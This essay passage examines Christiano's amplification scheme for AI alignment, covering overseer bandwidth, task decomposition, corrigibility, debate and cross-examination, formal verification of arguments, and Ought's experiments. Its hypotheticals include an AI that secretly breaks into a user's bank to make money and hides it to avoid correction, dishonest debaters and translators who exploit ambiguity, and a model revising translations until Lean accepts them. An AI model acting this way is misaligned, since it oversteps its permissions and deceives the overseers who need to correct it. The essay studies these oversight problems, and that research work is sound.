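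Christiano pictured a worker who responds only to the billion most common queries, which is about 30 bits and close to the level where he felt safe. Smaller pieces make it easier to believe that no worker will meet an attack, but each worker then knows less about whom she is helping, and the group has more chances to divide a question badly. Larger pieces ease those problems but move the workers towards the 100 bits at which Christiano no longer trusted them. The scheme needs pieces small enough to be safe but large enough for the workers to reason well together, and nobody has shown that such a size exists.

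## What people can no longer do when they see only small pieces

Worker 4 in the Mill Street run couldn't tell whether the street had a second main. An engineer who knew the street and read the whole note might have noticed. Dividing a task always risks losing this kind of knowledge, and the loss grows as the pieces shrink.

### How little a worker may read

William Saunders, who wrote a guide to what Christiano's scheme does and doesn't claim, noticed that people discussing it had two different overseers in mind. A *high-bandwidth overseer* gets between fifteen minutes and a day for each task. She can read whatever her helpers send back and as much of the input as she has time for, and she mainly needs to want to be helpful. A *low-bandwidth overseer* may read only inputs from a fixed, finite set, which limits both the question she receives and the replies to her own questions. She can pass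 on anything else behind a label, but she can't look at it.

Saunders converted Christiano's two guesses, 10⁸ inputs as probably safe and 10³⁰ as probably unsafe, into everyday sizes.

| What she reads | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Any phrase from a 10,000-word vocabulary | 2 words | 7 words |
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any string of lower-case letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
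| A greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

Typical English allows longer messages because the set can leave out strings of words that hardly anyone would write. The nine words Worker 7 read about old pipes and lead would exceed the limit in the first row even with the larger set, but would be within the limit in the second row even with the smaller one.

Because the set of possible inputs is finite, someone could in principle show the overseer every input, record her responses, and use the resulting table in her place. Christiano estimated that one person working full-time, at thirty seconds a question, could answer about 200,000 questions a year, so 500 people could fill a table of 10⁸ entries in a year. A table of 10³⁰ entries would be far too large to fill this way.

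The lookup table is attractive for security because it can't get tired or be persuaded, as a person can, and people can inspect its entries before relying on them. But Saunders pointed out that anyone who doubts that a task could be done with any number of lookups in such a table should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it. He concluded that in this version of the scheme, people must first work out explicitly how to reason, and the machine then learns from that instead of learning to reason from people.

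A competent high-bandwidth overseer could read a summary of a hard decision and might decide well without any theory of how to decide. Saunders thought that with a low-bandwidth overseer, people would first need to know how to divide tasks without losing ability or corrigibility, know exactly what "corrigible" means, and understand metaphilosophy well enough to do it through short questions and answers. Working this out made him more nervous about whether Christiano's approach would succeed.

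### The human transistor

Dai's main example of a skill lost through division was that of an expert translator, who needs to see whole sentences. He asked how a group of her copies, each seeing only a word or two, could match the best translation programs of the time, which were neural networks trained on pairs of sentences. The only method he could think of was for the copies to carry out the network's calculations by hand. Each copy would then be a "human transistor", ignoring everything she knew about the two languages, including what the words mean. This would work in a sense, because labels let such a group run any computation. But the translator's good intentions would not affect the result, and the group would be only as trustworthy as the network it copied.

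Christiano answered that the workers could translate by working out what the French means and then finding English that means the same. They might ask whether a phrase is an idiom, how its meaning depends on its parts, or which sentences in a database use a similar construction. A worker who sees the phrase "something you design for the present" and lists its possible meanings is using her knowledge of the language on an input small enough to be safe.

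At Dai's request, he sketched how workers would interpret a twenty-word sentence about restless schoolchildren. The workers try every way of cutting the sentence in two, ask for the likely meanings of each part, and judge how well each pair of meanings fits together. They repeat this process on each part, down to single words. If they don't save their answers, a phrase of n words leads to 3ⁿ⁻¹ questions about meaning, which is more than a billion for twenty words. Reusing answers leaves only 210 different phrases to ask about, though each may need a good deal of further analysis.

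Christiano's confidence came largely from a game in which someone names a task that seems impossible to divide and he suggests a way to divide it. He found it very hard to get stuck. That is some evidence, but getting from a plausible first division to a good translation takes much more work.

Dai also asked how the group would learn from its mistakes. When a customer sends back a bad translation, engineers can train a neural network on the correction, which adjusts the parts of the network that contributed to the error. In a large tree of small answers, it is hard to tell which one caused the error. Another participant suggested starting from the corrected translation and asking how each answer used to produce it would have to change, then doing the same one level down. Dai found the idea interesting but saw many difficulties. For example, the worker who combined the answers might have made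 the mistake, even if the answers she received were all correct.

Christiano's approach to translation relies on reasoning about linguistics, and Dai also suspected that machines could learn to translate before they could learn to reason like linguists. If so, the group would lag behind ordinary systems, even if it could eventually catch up. Christiano agreed that his scheme has this limitation in general. The example is weaker now that language models can both translate and discuss grammar, but the same gap could appear with another skill.

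### From translating to helping

Dai thought that knowing how to be helpful might be like knowing how to translate. Suppose Ana tells an assistant to make sure nobody complains about the pipes this winter. From everything he knows about Ana and about people who run cities, he understands that she wants pipes that work, and it doesn't occur to him to disconnect the complaints line. A worker who is asked only for the cheapest way to reduce complaints to zero may well suggest disconnecting it.

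Dai described what he does when he tries to be corrigible. He builds up a picture of the person from all the information he has, uses it to interpret her request, and then looks for an action that balances the request against her values and, most importantly, keeps her in control. He couldn't say in much detail how he does any of this. He argued that if dividing the work into small pieces removes such knowledge, the overseer will take everything too literally and have little independent sense of what the user needs.

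People who see large pieces may read something that corrupts them, but people who see only small pieces can't use much of what they know. The group could try to recover the missing knowledge from books, recordings or other people, but Dai thought the same problem would return, because a large piece might corrupt an outsider and a small one would again leave out most of what he knows. Dai also wondered what the group would then contribute. If its members do little more than carry out literal-minded tasks, engineers might as well train a model directly on the outside sources.

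One of Dai's examples was an AI system that is asked to make money and secretly hacks into the user's bank, not knowing that the user would object. In reply, Christiano called this a failure of competence. He said the system would be incorrigible if it hid the break-in because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. He thought people could much more plausibly prevent this kind of concealment, because the system has to go out of its way to do it. He hoped that a system that reliably avoids it, and is competent enough, would move towards what its users want as they correct its mistakes. He granted that Dai's concerns were relevant to this plan, mostly to the part about competence.

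The distinction helps, but a misunderstanding can also cut off the corrections. If a literal-minded worker has the complaints line disconnected, Ana stops hearing about burst pipes, just as she would if someone had disconnected it to deceive her.

Sometimes a worker needs little context to avoid this. The group that stored a description of Ana's values behind [plum] went wrong when someone asked which plan was best according to [plum]. Christiano recommended asking instead what to do, given that [plum] is the group's best guess about what the user values. A worker who gets this question still knows nothing about Ana, but she knows that there is a user, that the guess may be wrong, and that it may be worth checking with the user. Christiano admitted that he didn't know exactly what an overseer should do to be corrigible.

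### The impoverished overseer

Christiano was willing to give up such skills. He called the worker who answers only the billion most common questions an *impoverished overseer*, and accepted that after enough rounds of amplification the group might know no French.

Christiano cared about whether an overseer who sees only small pieces is still *universal*, meaning that enough copies of her, organised through repeated meta-execution, could become arbitrarily capable without getting stuck at some level. A universal group can still be ignorant of French, for example, but it can study dictionaries and translated books, consult French speakers, and store what it learns in its memory. Christiano thought this memory could be as rich as anything an ordinary system might learn from training. Deciding which sources to trust would still be a security problem, but he hoped at least to separate it from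 the problem of training the system.

Universality in the weakest sense is easy to get, because even a group of people who each act as a single transistor has it. Christiano's scheme also requires the workers to become capable through steps they understand well enough for their good intentions to make a difference.

He described a "core" for reasoning, a set of simple questions that would be enough for this. Anyone with a table of people's answers to those questions could produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour by consulting it enough times. He argued that some core must exist if people are universal, since the set of all questions a person could put into words in a lifetime would be one. People would probably have to understand intelligence better to find a small core. He expected it to look like a solution to metaphilosophy, one that automates the way people answer philosophical questions.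 He put the chance that amplification, if it worked well, would use a core people understood at about 50%. Otherwise, he expected it to use a messy one learned from humans.

This brings Christiano close to Dai's demand for a deep understanding of philosophical reasoning. He estimates an even chance that a successful version would include something like that understanding.

### Labelling a picture one pixel at a time

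Recognising a picture raises the same difficulty as translation, since people can see at a glance that something is a cat without knowing how they do it. Christiano used a game to test whether people could still do this when the task was divided into small pieces. The game was inspired by Geoffrey Irving, a colleague with whom he proposed debate. Two players try to convince a judge about the contents of an image. One might say that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears. If the other disagrees, the first defends the claim with a simpler one, such as that two lines meeting at about 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at.

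Christiano had played three rounds and believed that the honest player could win quite easily. He took this as a strong sign that amplification could classify images by following the same tree of claims up from the pixels.

Three rounds is not many, and going up the tree may be much harder than going down it. The players can see the whole picture and choose which claim to dispute. If each dispute halves the disputed area, twenty disputes are enough to pick out one pixel in a million. Workers who start from the pixels don't know which ones matter, so they may have to combine reports on all million before anyone suspects that the picture shows a cat. The game is therefore better evidence that a judge with a tiny view can check an answer than that workers with tiny views can find one.

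### Whether it could compete

Christiano wanted a system about as capable as one developers could build without his safeguards. If the safe system translated much worse, people would have a reason to use the one without safeguards. In a later discussion with Dai, the AI alignment researcher Evan Hubinger said a low-bandwidth overseer seemed to him "unlikely to be competitive". He thought it would be nice if the approach worked, but expected that people would have to deal with strange inputs some other way. He also expected humans to drop out of the process fairly early, once a model had learned to divide tasks by consulting copies of itself.

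Hubinger was looking for a kind of security that doesn't depend on short inputs. In *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (evhub, 2019), he pointed out that if people define a safe model by its behaviour, they can verify that it is safe only by testing every input. That is possible in few cases, such as a table of 10⁸ entries. He wanted to define safety by how a model works inside, so that an amplified overseer could check it by inspecting the model, however long the model's inputs are. This requires an exact account of what a corrigible model looks like on the inside, and he acknowledged that he had no definition he was happy with.

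Dai also saw a problem with competitiveness. The corrigible system under discussion would follow its user's short-term preferences, such as her wish to stay in control. But an argument from her own AI system might change her mind, and she might lose control without realising it. Dai asked how a system that relied on her limited understanding could keep up with rivals that understood far better what would serve their users' long-term goals.

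Christiano had not settled on small pieces and, when Dai last heard, was evenly divided between the two kinds of overseer. According to Saunders, Christiano thought small pieces were the most likely way to make the overseer secure, but that it might also be possible to use an insecure overseer and train the final model to behave acceptably even in the worst case.

### The infinite bureaucracy

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had worked at several startups, argued that people can't divide hard problems even when they each have a day and can read what they like. If he is right, they won't manage it when each person sees only seven words at a time. He called his argument an uncharitable rant and said that his considered opinions were usually kinder.

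Wentworth described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy. Its defenders say that its workers, unlike real bureaucrats, would all be trying to help. Wentworth replied that most real bureaucrats are decent people who are trying to help, and their organisations still perform badly because coordinating people is difficult and few are good at it. He expected a business owner who doesn't know the law and a lawyer who doesn't know what she wants to produce a worse contract than a business owner who is also a legal expert. People have had strong financial reasons for centuries to solve this problem, but he thought they still had no good general solution.

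An engineer who replied to him had often designed complicated devices in teams of about ten. The members constantly had to explain things to one another, until they all understood much of the same material. On one project he sketched algorithms, read specifications for lasers and worked out what the users needed, because the best solution to a problem with the laser was sometimes a different algorithm. He thought that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have wrecked the project.

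Wentworth also worried about which messages would reach the top of a huge tree. Suppose a worker far down ignores his question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message is compelling enough, the worker above passes it on, and it competes with similar messages from other branches. The messages that reach the top will be the ones people found hardest to hold back, whether or not they are true. Ana could then receive an unreasonably compelling argument even though no attacker wrote it.

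Dai was himself sceptical about HCH, but he thought Wentworth was too confident. Economists attribute most of organisations' inefficiency to their members wanting different things. Copies of one person want the same thing, and in theory HCH has unlimited free labour for coordination, so Dai asked why it should have the same problems as a company.

Wentworth answered that people with a common goal still have to find out what is worth doing and which decisions led to which results. Another participant described a shared house during the pandemic, where the residents trusted one another to be honest about the risks they took but often spent hours a week negotiating rules. Most of the negotiating stopped once they agreed that anyone could do as they liked and pay the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. Dai replied that a lot of discussion is not necessarily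 a serious problem if labour is free. This answers the complaint that discussion takes too much labour, but it doesn't solve the engineer's problem, because extra workers can talk for longer without any of them seeing the laser and the algorithm together.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, added that AI workers could develop a sophisticated way of working together once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. He also noted that a hundred rounds of amplification with two sub-questions each would approximate a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, which could use strategies very different from those of any human bureaucracy. Wentworth accepted the first point and said testing it on people should be a high priority. He was not persuaded by the second, because real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, though he thought a small team of copies of himself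 would do far better than he could alone.

Someone else objected that companies with more employees tend to be worth more, so dividing work must often help. Wentworth agreed that many tasks divide well, as assembly lines show, and he was more hopeful about mathematics than about anything involving the real world. But an attempt to align AI by dividing the work fails if any part of the problem can't be divided.

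Christiano can reply that he needs only the abilities that keep a group universal and corrigible. Recognising that a moral argument has gone wrong might be one of them. If Ana can do this only when she sees the whole argument, her copies will lose the ability, much as the translator's copies lost their French, and they will have no reference like a dictionary to replace it.

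## Imprecise language in arguments and in instructions

Dai doubted instructions partly because natural language is imprecise. Even careful workers can approve a bad argument because they understand a word differently, and their instructions are written in the same imprecise language.

An expression is *ambiguous* if it has separate meanings. "The Mill Street main has failed" can mean that the pipe no longer holds water or that it didn't pass an inspection.

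A *vague* expression has one meaning with no sharp boundary. A pipe laid in 1850 is old and one laid last month isn't, but pipes don't become old in any particular year, and learning more about pipes wouldn't reveal such a year.

Other sentences are clear enough but *depend on context*. "The nearest valve is shut" refers to one valve if an engineer says it in Mill Street and to another if she says it at the reservoir. Meta-execution withholds context on purpose, so a worker who opens a label and finds that sentence may have no way to tell which valve it refers to.

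### An argument that changes the subject

A contractor sends Ana a new argument:

> Every failed main is losing water. The Mill Street main is a failed main. So the Mill Street main is losing water.

The main is in fact watertight, but an inspector failed it last week because one of its valves had no serial number. Three workers check the argument.

| Worker | Question she receives | What she relies on | Her reply |
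|---|---|---|---|
| A | Does the conclusion follow? | The pattern "every [violet] is [pink]; [brown] is [violet]; so [brown] is [pink]" | Yes |
| B | Is the first premise true? | Her knowledge that broken pipes leak | Yes |
| C | Is the second premise true? | The inspection records, which list Mill Street as "failed" | Yes |

Every worker answers correctly, given what she takes the words to mean, but the group tells Ana something false. Separate labels for the two uses of "failed main" wouldn't help, because a worker who opened both would find the same two words and say they match. A vote among copies of Worker C wouldn't help either, since they would all look in the same records.

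A fuller reply, such as "Yes, it failed its inspection last week", would have exposed the mistake. Whoever received it could ask whether every main that fails an inspection is losing water, and the answer would be no. Worker C could also put the meaning behind a label and reply "yes, in sense [tan]". The worker above her could then ask, without opening the label, whether the first premise is also true in sense [tan]. But someone has to think of attaching a meaning to this word, and neither B nor C has a reason to, because each sees only one use of it.

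Vague words allow a slower version of the same trick. It seems safe to say that if a pipe isn't old, a pipe laid one year earlier isn't old either. If 150 workers each approve one step of this kind, starting from a pipe laid in 2026, the group will conclude that a pipe from 1876 isn't old.

### A paragraph that two experts misread

Christiano gave an example of safe workers forming an unsafe group, in which one worker asks what the user wants and then what behaviour is best according to those values. The example itself led to a misunderstanding. Saunders and Dai, who knew Christiano's scheme well, both tried to work out what the worker should have done differently.

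Saunders thought the danger came from using a better model of the user for the second question than for the first. The system could then predict that the user would correct it, and avoid the correction. He inferred that the two questions would be acceptable if both used the same model, or if the system optimised only mildly. Christiano replied that the second question would never be robustly safe, even with a very good model and very mild optimisation.

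Dai had assumed that a description of someone's values would include any uncertainty about them, and that the second question would take this into account. Leaving it out seemed too obvious a mistake for Christiano to have meant, so Dai took the example to be about giving more weight to keeping the user in control. Christiano answered that uncertainty wasn't enough, because the system also had to represent that these were supposed to be the *user's* values.

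Dai guessed that the paragraph had confused more than 80% of readers too, and said one more sentence, beginning "instead, to be corrigible, it should", could have prevented the confusion. Christiano agreed that the paragraph was confusing but didn't think he could write that sentence well, since he didn't know exactly how it should end. He thought readers had probably misunderstood his clarification as well.

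The word "corrigible" had caused a bigger misunderstanding. Christiano had listed things a corrigible system helps its user do, such as clarifying her preferences and staying in control of her resources. Dai concluded that such a system must understand people nearly as well as a human does, and wrote a long critique on that basis. Christiano had meant that the system helps as well as it can, however limited its abilities. He then added that even this wasn't exactly right and that he had no simple definition.

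This is one exchange about a difficult passage that wasn't written as a manual, and an instruction like "answer yes or no" is much harder to misread. Still, it suggests problems that a manual for thousands of workers would have. Saunders discovered his mistake because he wrote out his interpretation in full and the author was there to reject it. A worker with twenty seconds for each operation can't do that. If the workers are copies of one person, they will probably all misread an instruction in the same way, so voting won't correct the error, and the manual itself will have created a security hole.

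Length makes this worse. If a manual contains 200 instructions and each reader has an independent 99% chance of understanding each one, only about 13% of readers will understand them all.

People who write a manual can test it on readers and rewrite the parts that readers find confusing. This should remove most ordinary confusion, but it can't clarify an instruction whose meaning the writers haven't worked out themselves. That is currently the case for the instructions that matter most for safety, such as how to be corrigible.

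### Definitions and questions to the author

In the second half of 2019, Elizabeth Barnes, Christiano and two colleagues at OpenAI studied ambiguity in debates between people. One debater honestly defended the right answer to a tricky physics problem, and the other defended a wrong answer by any means that worked. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

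When debaters could write whatever they liked, the debates didn't work reliably, even with clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on each. Dishonest debaters claimed not to understand awkward questions and raised new ones. The team then made the debaters narrow their dispute to one small claim at a time. This exposed the problem of ambiguity, because it was hard to tell what a claim meant without the rest of the argument.

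In one problem, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floated in a tub. A dishonest debater argued that the iceberg's displacement would increase when the air escaped, so the water would spill over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the spill depends on the displacement of the ice and air together, which doesn't increase. The debater could defend either step by choosing what "the iceberg" meant.

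Defining "the iceberg" would settle this, but "displacement" was ambiguous too, and so was the "weight" that a definition of displacement might mention. The meaning chosen for any of these words could determine whether a claim was true. The debaters had about 250 characters to explain themselves, and a low-bandwidth overseer might be able to read even less. A fixed list of definitions also covers only the ambiguities its authors have noticed. Defining a vague word can also change what a claim means. If the city defined an old pipe as one laid before 1950, a claim about old pipes would mean something slightly different from what its author meant.

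Another remedy is to ask the author what he meant. The team took a debater's claim to mean whatever a copy of the debater, made when he wrote the claim, would say it meant. One member of the team was less sure that this would work for the question that starts a debate, because the answer might depend on something the person asking had never considered. For example, Ana may ask what would be fair to future residents without having decided whether they include people who move to the city later.

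Asking for clarification also depends on the author wanting to be understood. A dishonest author can wait to see which step is challenged and then choose the meaning that protects it.

### Cross-examination

The team responded by putting the question to a copy of the debater who doesn't know which step is under attack. Suppose a debater claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). He supports this with two smaller claims, that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If his opponent challenges the first, he lists 2, 3 and 5. If she challenges the second, he lists 5 and 7. Each list looks fine on its own, but he has counted 5 twice.

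His opponent asks a copy of him to define "between 5 and 10" using "greater than" and "less than". If the copy says it means greater than 5 and at most 10, the second claim is false, because only 7 qualifies. If the copy includes 5, she can point out that the two ranges overlap, so nobody can simply add the two counts. If different copies disagree, she shows the judge the inconsistency. The judge doesn't have to read the rest of the questioning.

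Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team replayed the debate from an earlier point whenever an answer surprised the opponent. They also designed a version in which each debater has a partner who leaves the room, but hadn't tested it. Meta-execution would suit cross-examination better, because the system already keeps earlier versions of each worker. Somebody could ask an earlier version of Worker C what she meant by "failed", before anyone told her why it mattered.

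In an idealised model, cross-examination greatly extends the range of problems a judge with little time can settle, from those a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory (the class PSPACE) to some whose solutions are exponentially longer than the question (NEXP). The proof assumes that each debater knows everything the other knows and can handle enormous objects. The team wrote that it also seemed to help in practice, but gave no success rate.

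They expected that a debater might give evasive answers, although he should then be unable to base any argument on the disputed term. The rules also reward him for being unpredictable to his opponent's copies while agreeing with his own, which might make training unstable. One commenter pointed out that an opponent could ask something so obscure that two honest copies would answer it differently. Cross-examination also doesn't help if an argument is so long that the honest debater can't find the flaw.

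Vague questions are harder still. Another commenter raised the question "Are viruses alive?", which people can drop once they understand all the facts. They can't drop "Is it right to do A or B?", because they still have to choose. Cross-examination can show that someone has used "right" in two senses, but not which sense Ana should care about.

### Arguments in a formal language

Dai's alternative, a formal language, could have stopped the contractor immediately. In the proof assistant Lean, for example, people write statements and proofs in an exact notation, and the program checks every inference mechanically. If the contractor had to use one symbol for broken pipes and another for pipes that failed an inspection, Lean would reject his conclusion.

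Dai thought this was a long way off for philosophy, but research mathematics has quickly come closer to it. According to *EconCSLib* (2026), a project that uses Lean for research in economics and computation, by early 2026 the leading language models could translate a paper's definitions, theorems and proofs into Lean well enough to verify non-trivial parts of the paper.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what the author meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with three formal versions of the theorem "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum", all of which Lean accepts as well-formed. One is right. Another swaps "every" and "some", so it states that for each point in the set there is some point where the function is at least as high, which is trivially true because every point is as high as itself. The third is false because it leaves out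 the condition that the set isn't empty. The English sentence leaves it out too, so a faithful translator has to know what mathematicians mean and add the conditions they take for granted. In the paper's pilot study, 19% of one leading system's translations of graduate-level statements changed the meaning.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on 227 statements from university textbooks. They counted a translation as faithful if Lean accepted it and two language models each rated its match to the original at least nine out of ten. Only one of these judges was available for the two newest systems.

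| System | Lean accepted | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with search, drafting and Lean's error messages | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

Human reviewers confirmed that most of the rejected translations from the second system were wrong. The system used error messages to keep revising until Lean accepted a translation, which had an effect much like that of training on approval. Across the versions Zhang and colleagues tested, the messages raised the share of statements Lean accepted by 49 percentage points, but nearly half of that gain came from statements that failed the test of meaning.

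The two newest systems may be better than the table suggests. A further review classified only 4 of their 54 rejected translations as errors and attributed 32 of the rejections to the judge alone, which would raise the systems' rate to about 90%. But that review relied on language models, one of which had written half of the translations, and nobody reviewed the translations the judge had accepted.

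Even experts can disagree about whether a translation is faithful. In a random sample from another system, pairs of human reviewers agreed on 76–91% of cases. One disputed statement was about sets of matrices that contain the inverse of each of their members. Lean's mathematical library assigns an inverse of zero to matrices that have no inverse, which made the translated statement false. One reviewer still gave it ten out of ten, while the others gave it five and two.

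### Checking a different proof

Ana wants to know whether the contractor's argument supports his conclusion, as well as whether the conclusion is true, so the translation has to preserve his reasoning. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true statement about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model returned a correct proof with the right factors, and Lean accepted it.

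The same thing can happen in research that very few people can check. OpenAI has announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. It published the proof as an English paper with a Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean version of one lemma is weaker than the lemma in the paper, and that another step uses a different bound and different reasoning. They accept that the Lean proof establishes the theorem, but say it is no evidence that the paper's argument is right. They don't claim that the paper is wrong.

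*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) notes that the field has no precise, checkable definition of a faithful proof, and tries to supply one for Euclid's geometry by dividing each proof into segments and translating them separately.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can always tell whether a mathematical text has a faithful translation. Their example is a textbook that defines a number as the smallest n for which a certain equation has no solution, and then makes a trivial claim about that number. If there is no such n, the claim doesn't refer to anything and the program should refuse to translate it. No algorithm can decide for all equations whether such an n exists. But this result is about the worst case, and people can't decide all such cases either. It rules out a perfect translator but leaves open how good a translator could be on the arguments people actually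 make.

### Ethical and philosophical arguments

Ordinary arguments have few of the agreed definitions that help in mathematics, and it is harder to measure how well they have been translated into a formal language. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey of translation into a basic formal logic, warns that comparisons between papers are unreliable without a standard method of evaluation.

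Some systems already attempt the whole task. In *ReviewScore* (2025), a language model rewrites a criticism from a peer review as premises and a conclusion, then translates them into formal logic. A program checks whether the conclusion follows, and the model translates the formulas back into English to check whether they still match the original. Bastounis and colleagues object to this kind of back-translation check in mathematics, because the translation back can also be unfaithful.

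*Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) instructs a model to add unstated premises if needed. This is often fair to the argument's author, since people leave obvious things out. But anyone can make any argument valid by adding the premise that if the stated premises are true, so is the conclusion. A certificate of validity is therefore of little use until somebody has judged the added premises.

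Researchers have also formalised philosophers' arguments by hand. Alan Gewirth argued for a principle related to the golden rule, that a person should respect certain basic rights of those her actions affect as well as her own. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) describes how Fuenmayor and Benzmüller rebuilt his argument in Isabelle, another proof assistant, and showed that it is valid in the logic they used. They also used software to check that the assumptions don't contradict one another. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) adds that the tools revealed some minor problems in Gewirth's argument and helped to fix them. This is an achievement for Dai's second route, because a machine checked every inference in a substantial moral argument, although it didn't check whether "ought" in that logic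 means what Gewirth meant by it.

Formalisation can also reveal overlooked options. Another group encoded Derek Parfit's repugnant conclusion, the claim that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Some philosophers had avoided it by denying that "better than" is transitive, that is, that A must be better than C if A is better than B and B is better than C. The encoding suggested that they might only need to weaken transitivity. The group left it to philosophers to decide whether this makes the conclusion more or less attractive.

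*Higher-order Logic as Lingua Franca* (2020) reports that a set of arguments can be consistent when each is treated as a closed unit, but inconsistent once their inner structure is filled in. A worker in meta-execution who compares only labels could therefore approve a combination of claims whose contents conflict.

It is also hard to say when a philosophical translation is good enough. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) describes the process as a virtuous circle. People judge the translation of a sentence partly by its role in the argument, and they judge the argument by its sentences, so they have to adjust both repeatedly. The process also gives the translator a lot of freedom, which is a risk if the translator wants to persuade.

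The argument that Ana's city should care equally about residents five hundred years from now relies on the premise that distance in time is no different in kind from distance in space. If the premise means only that both are ways of being far away, nearly everyone will agree, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If it means that neither kind of distance ever matters morally in itself, the conclusion follows, but the premise assumes most of what the argument was supposed to show. Anyone who formalises the argument has to choose between these meanings. An honest translator would show Ana the choice, which may be the most useful thing formalisation can do for her. A dishonest translator could choose the second meaning, have Lean verify the proof, and show her the original English sentence, which she would take in the first sense.

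Every translation may lose some of the meaning. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) builds a logic for Kant's rule that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. But someone who breaks a promise to save a life might describe her principle as breaking promises or as saving lives, and the verdict may depend on which description she enters. A translator can give a vague word like "harm" an exact boundary that nobody had in mind, or replace it with an undefined symbol for the software to reason about. With an undefined symbol, the inferences are secure, but a person still has to read a premise such as "leaving the old pipes in place harms future residents" in ordinary language and decide whether it is true.

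## Experiments with people who follow explicit procedures

Even after a program has checked every inference in an argument, a person has to decide whether to believe each premise. In meta-execution, that person sees the premise and very little else. In January 2020, Ought published the closest test of how well people make this judgment.

### Judging a film review one step at a time

Each argument was about a film review. A member of Ought's staff, acting as the expert, read a whole review and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure the claim was true or at least 90% sure it was false. Either way, the expert then argued for the claim, dividing it into smaller claims and backing each with short quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, picked out quotations that undermined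 each step.

The judges hadn't read the review. Some saw the main claim and the smaller claims, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the smaller ones were true. Others saw just one smaller claim, with the quotations for and against it. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed. These judges had much the same job as Worker 7 in the Mill Street run, who read one premise about old pipes and decided whether it was true.

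Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Some judges saw the full arguments, which had about four steps each. Others saw only the claim, or the claim with quotations but no smaller claims in between. Ought collected 2,722 judgments across the three versions.

| What each judge saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
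| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of a full argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

(The first two rows cover all 51 arguments that Ought prepared.)

People who saw only the claim gave a median estimate of 50% for true and false claims alike, so judges who saw more must have learned something from the arguments. With the full arguments, the method accepted eleven claims, ten of which were true, for a precision of 0.91. There were 24 true claims in total, so its recall was only 0.42. It got 69% of the verdicts right, compared with the 51% a judge would have got right by rejecting every claim.

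Eleven accepted claims are too few to say much about precision. If the judges had accepted one more false claim, precision would have fallen from 0.91 to 0.83, about the same as for claims that came with quotations but no smaller claims. Ought said that its results didn't show whether dividing the arguments further had made a difference. The judges of full arguments also sometimes saw more text, which would have given them an advantage even if dividing the arguments didn't help.

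### One sceptic among thirty

Since several people judged each step, Ought had to decide whose estimate to count and how high it had to be. It chose these settings after seeing the data, looking for the ones that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. For the full arguments, the best choice was to count roughly the lowest estimate anyone gave and to require only 23%. Other choices did worse:

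| Estimate counted for each step | Pass mark | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the lowest | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| About the lowest | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| A quarter of the way up | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| The middle one | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The settings mattered so much because the judges disagreed. People who saw the same claim and the same quotations often gave very different probabilities. They also tended to believe what they read. For most steps, the average estimate was above 50%, even when the expert knew the claim was false. Some true claims seemed obvious to everyone, but the judges never all agreed that a false claim was obviously false.

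A majority vote would therefore have been a poor safeguard. The method worked best when it gave a veto to whichever judge was most suspicious.

The veto also explains why the method rejected so many true claims. Each full argument received about 32 judgments, and a single low one was enough to reject it. Suppose every judge has a 3% chance of badly underrating a sound step, and the judges err independently. The chance that all 32 judgments are high enough is then 0.97³², or about 38%, so the method would reject 62% of true claims even if every argument for them was perfect. The judges rejected 58%. Ought hoped to extend the method to arguments about whole collections of books, but an argument with a hundred steps would need about 750 judgments at the same number of judgments per step. With a 3% error rate, almost no true claims would pass. Longer arguments would need judges who agree much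 more closely, or a rule that lets somebody overturn a mistaken veto.

### Kids, brats and missing evidence

Ought looked closely at one of the middling settings to find out why the judges went wrong. Under that setting, the method accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones.

One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The expert supported it with two quotations from the review, that "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and that the film "becomes a movie about slumming brats". (Ought simplified the wording when it described the case.) Someone who sees only these words could reasonably picture teenagers, but the rest of the review makes clear that the critic meant immature people in their twenties, since it mentions that one of the activists has graduated from college.

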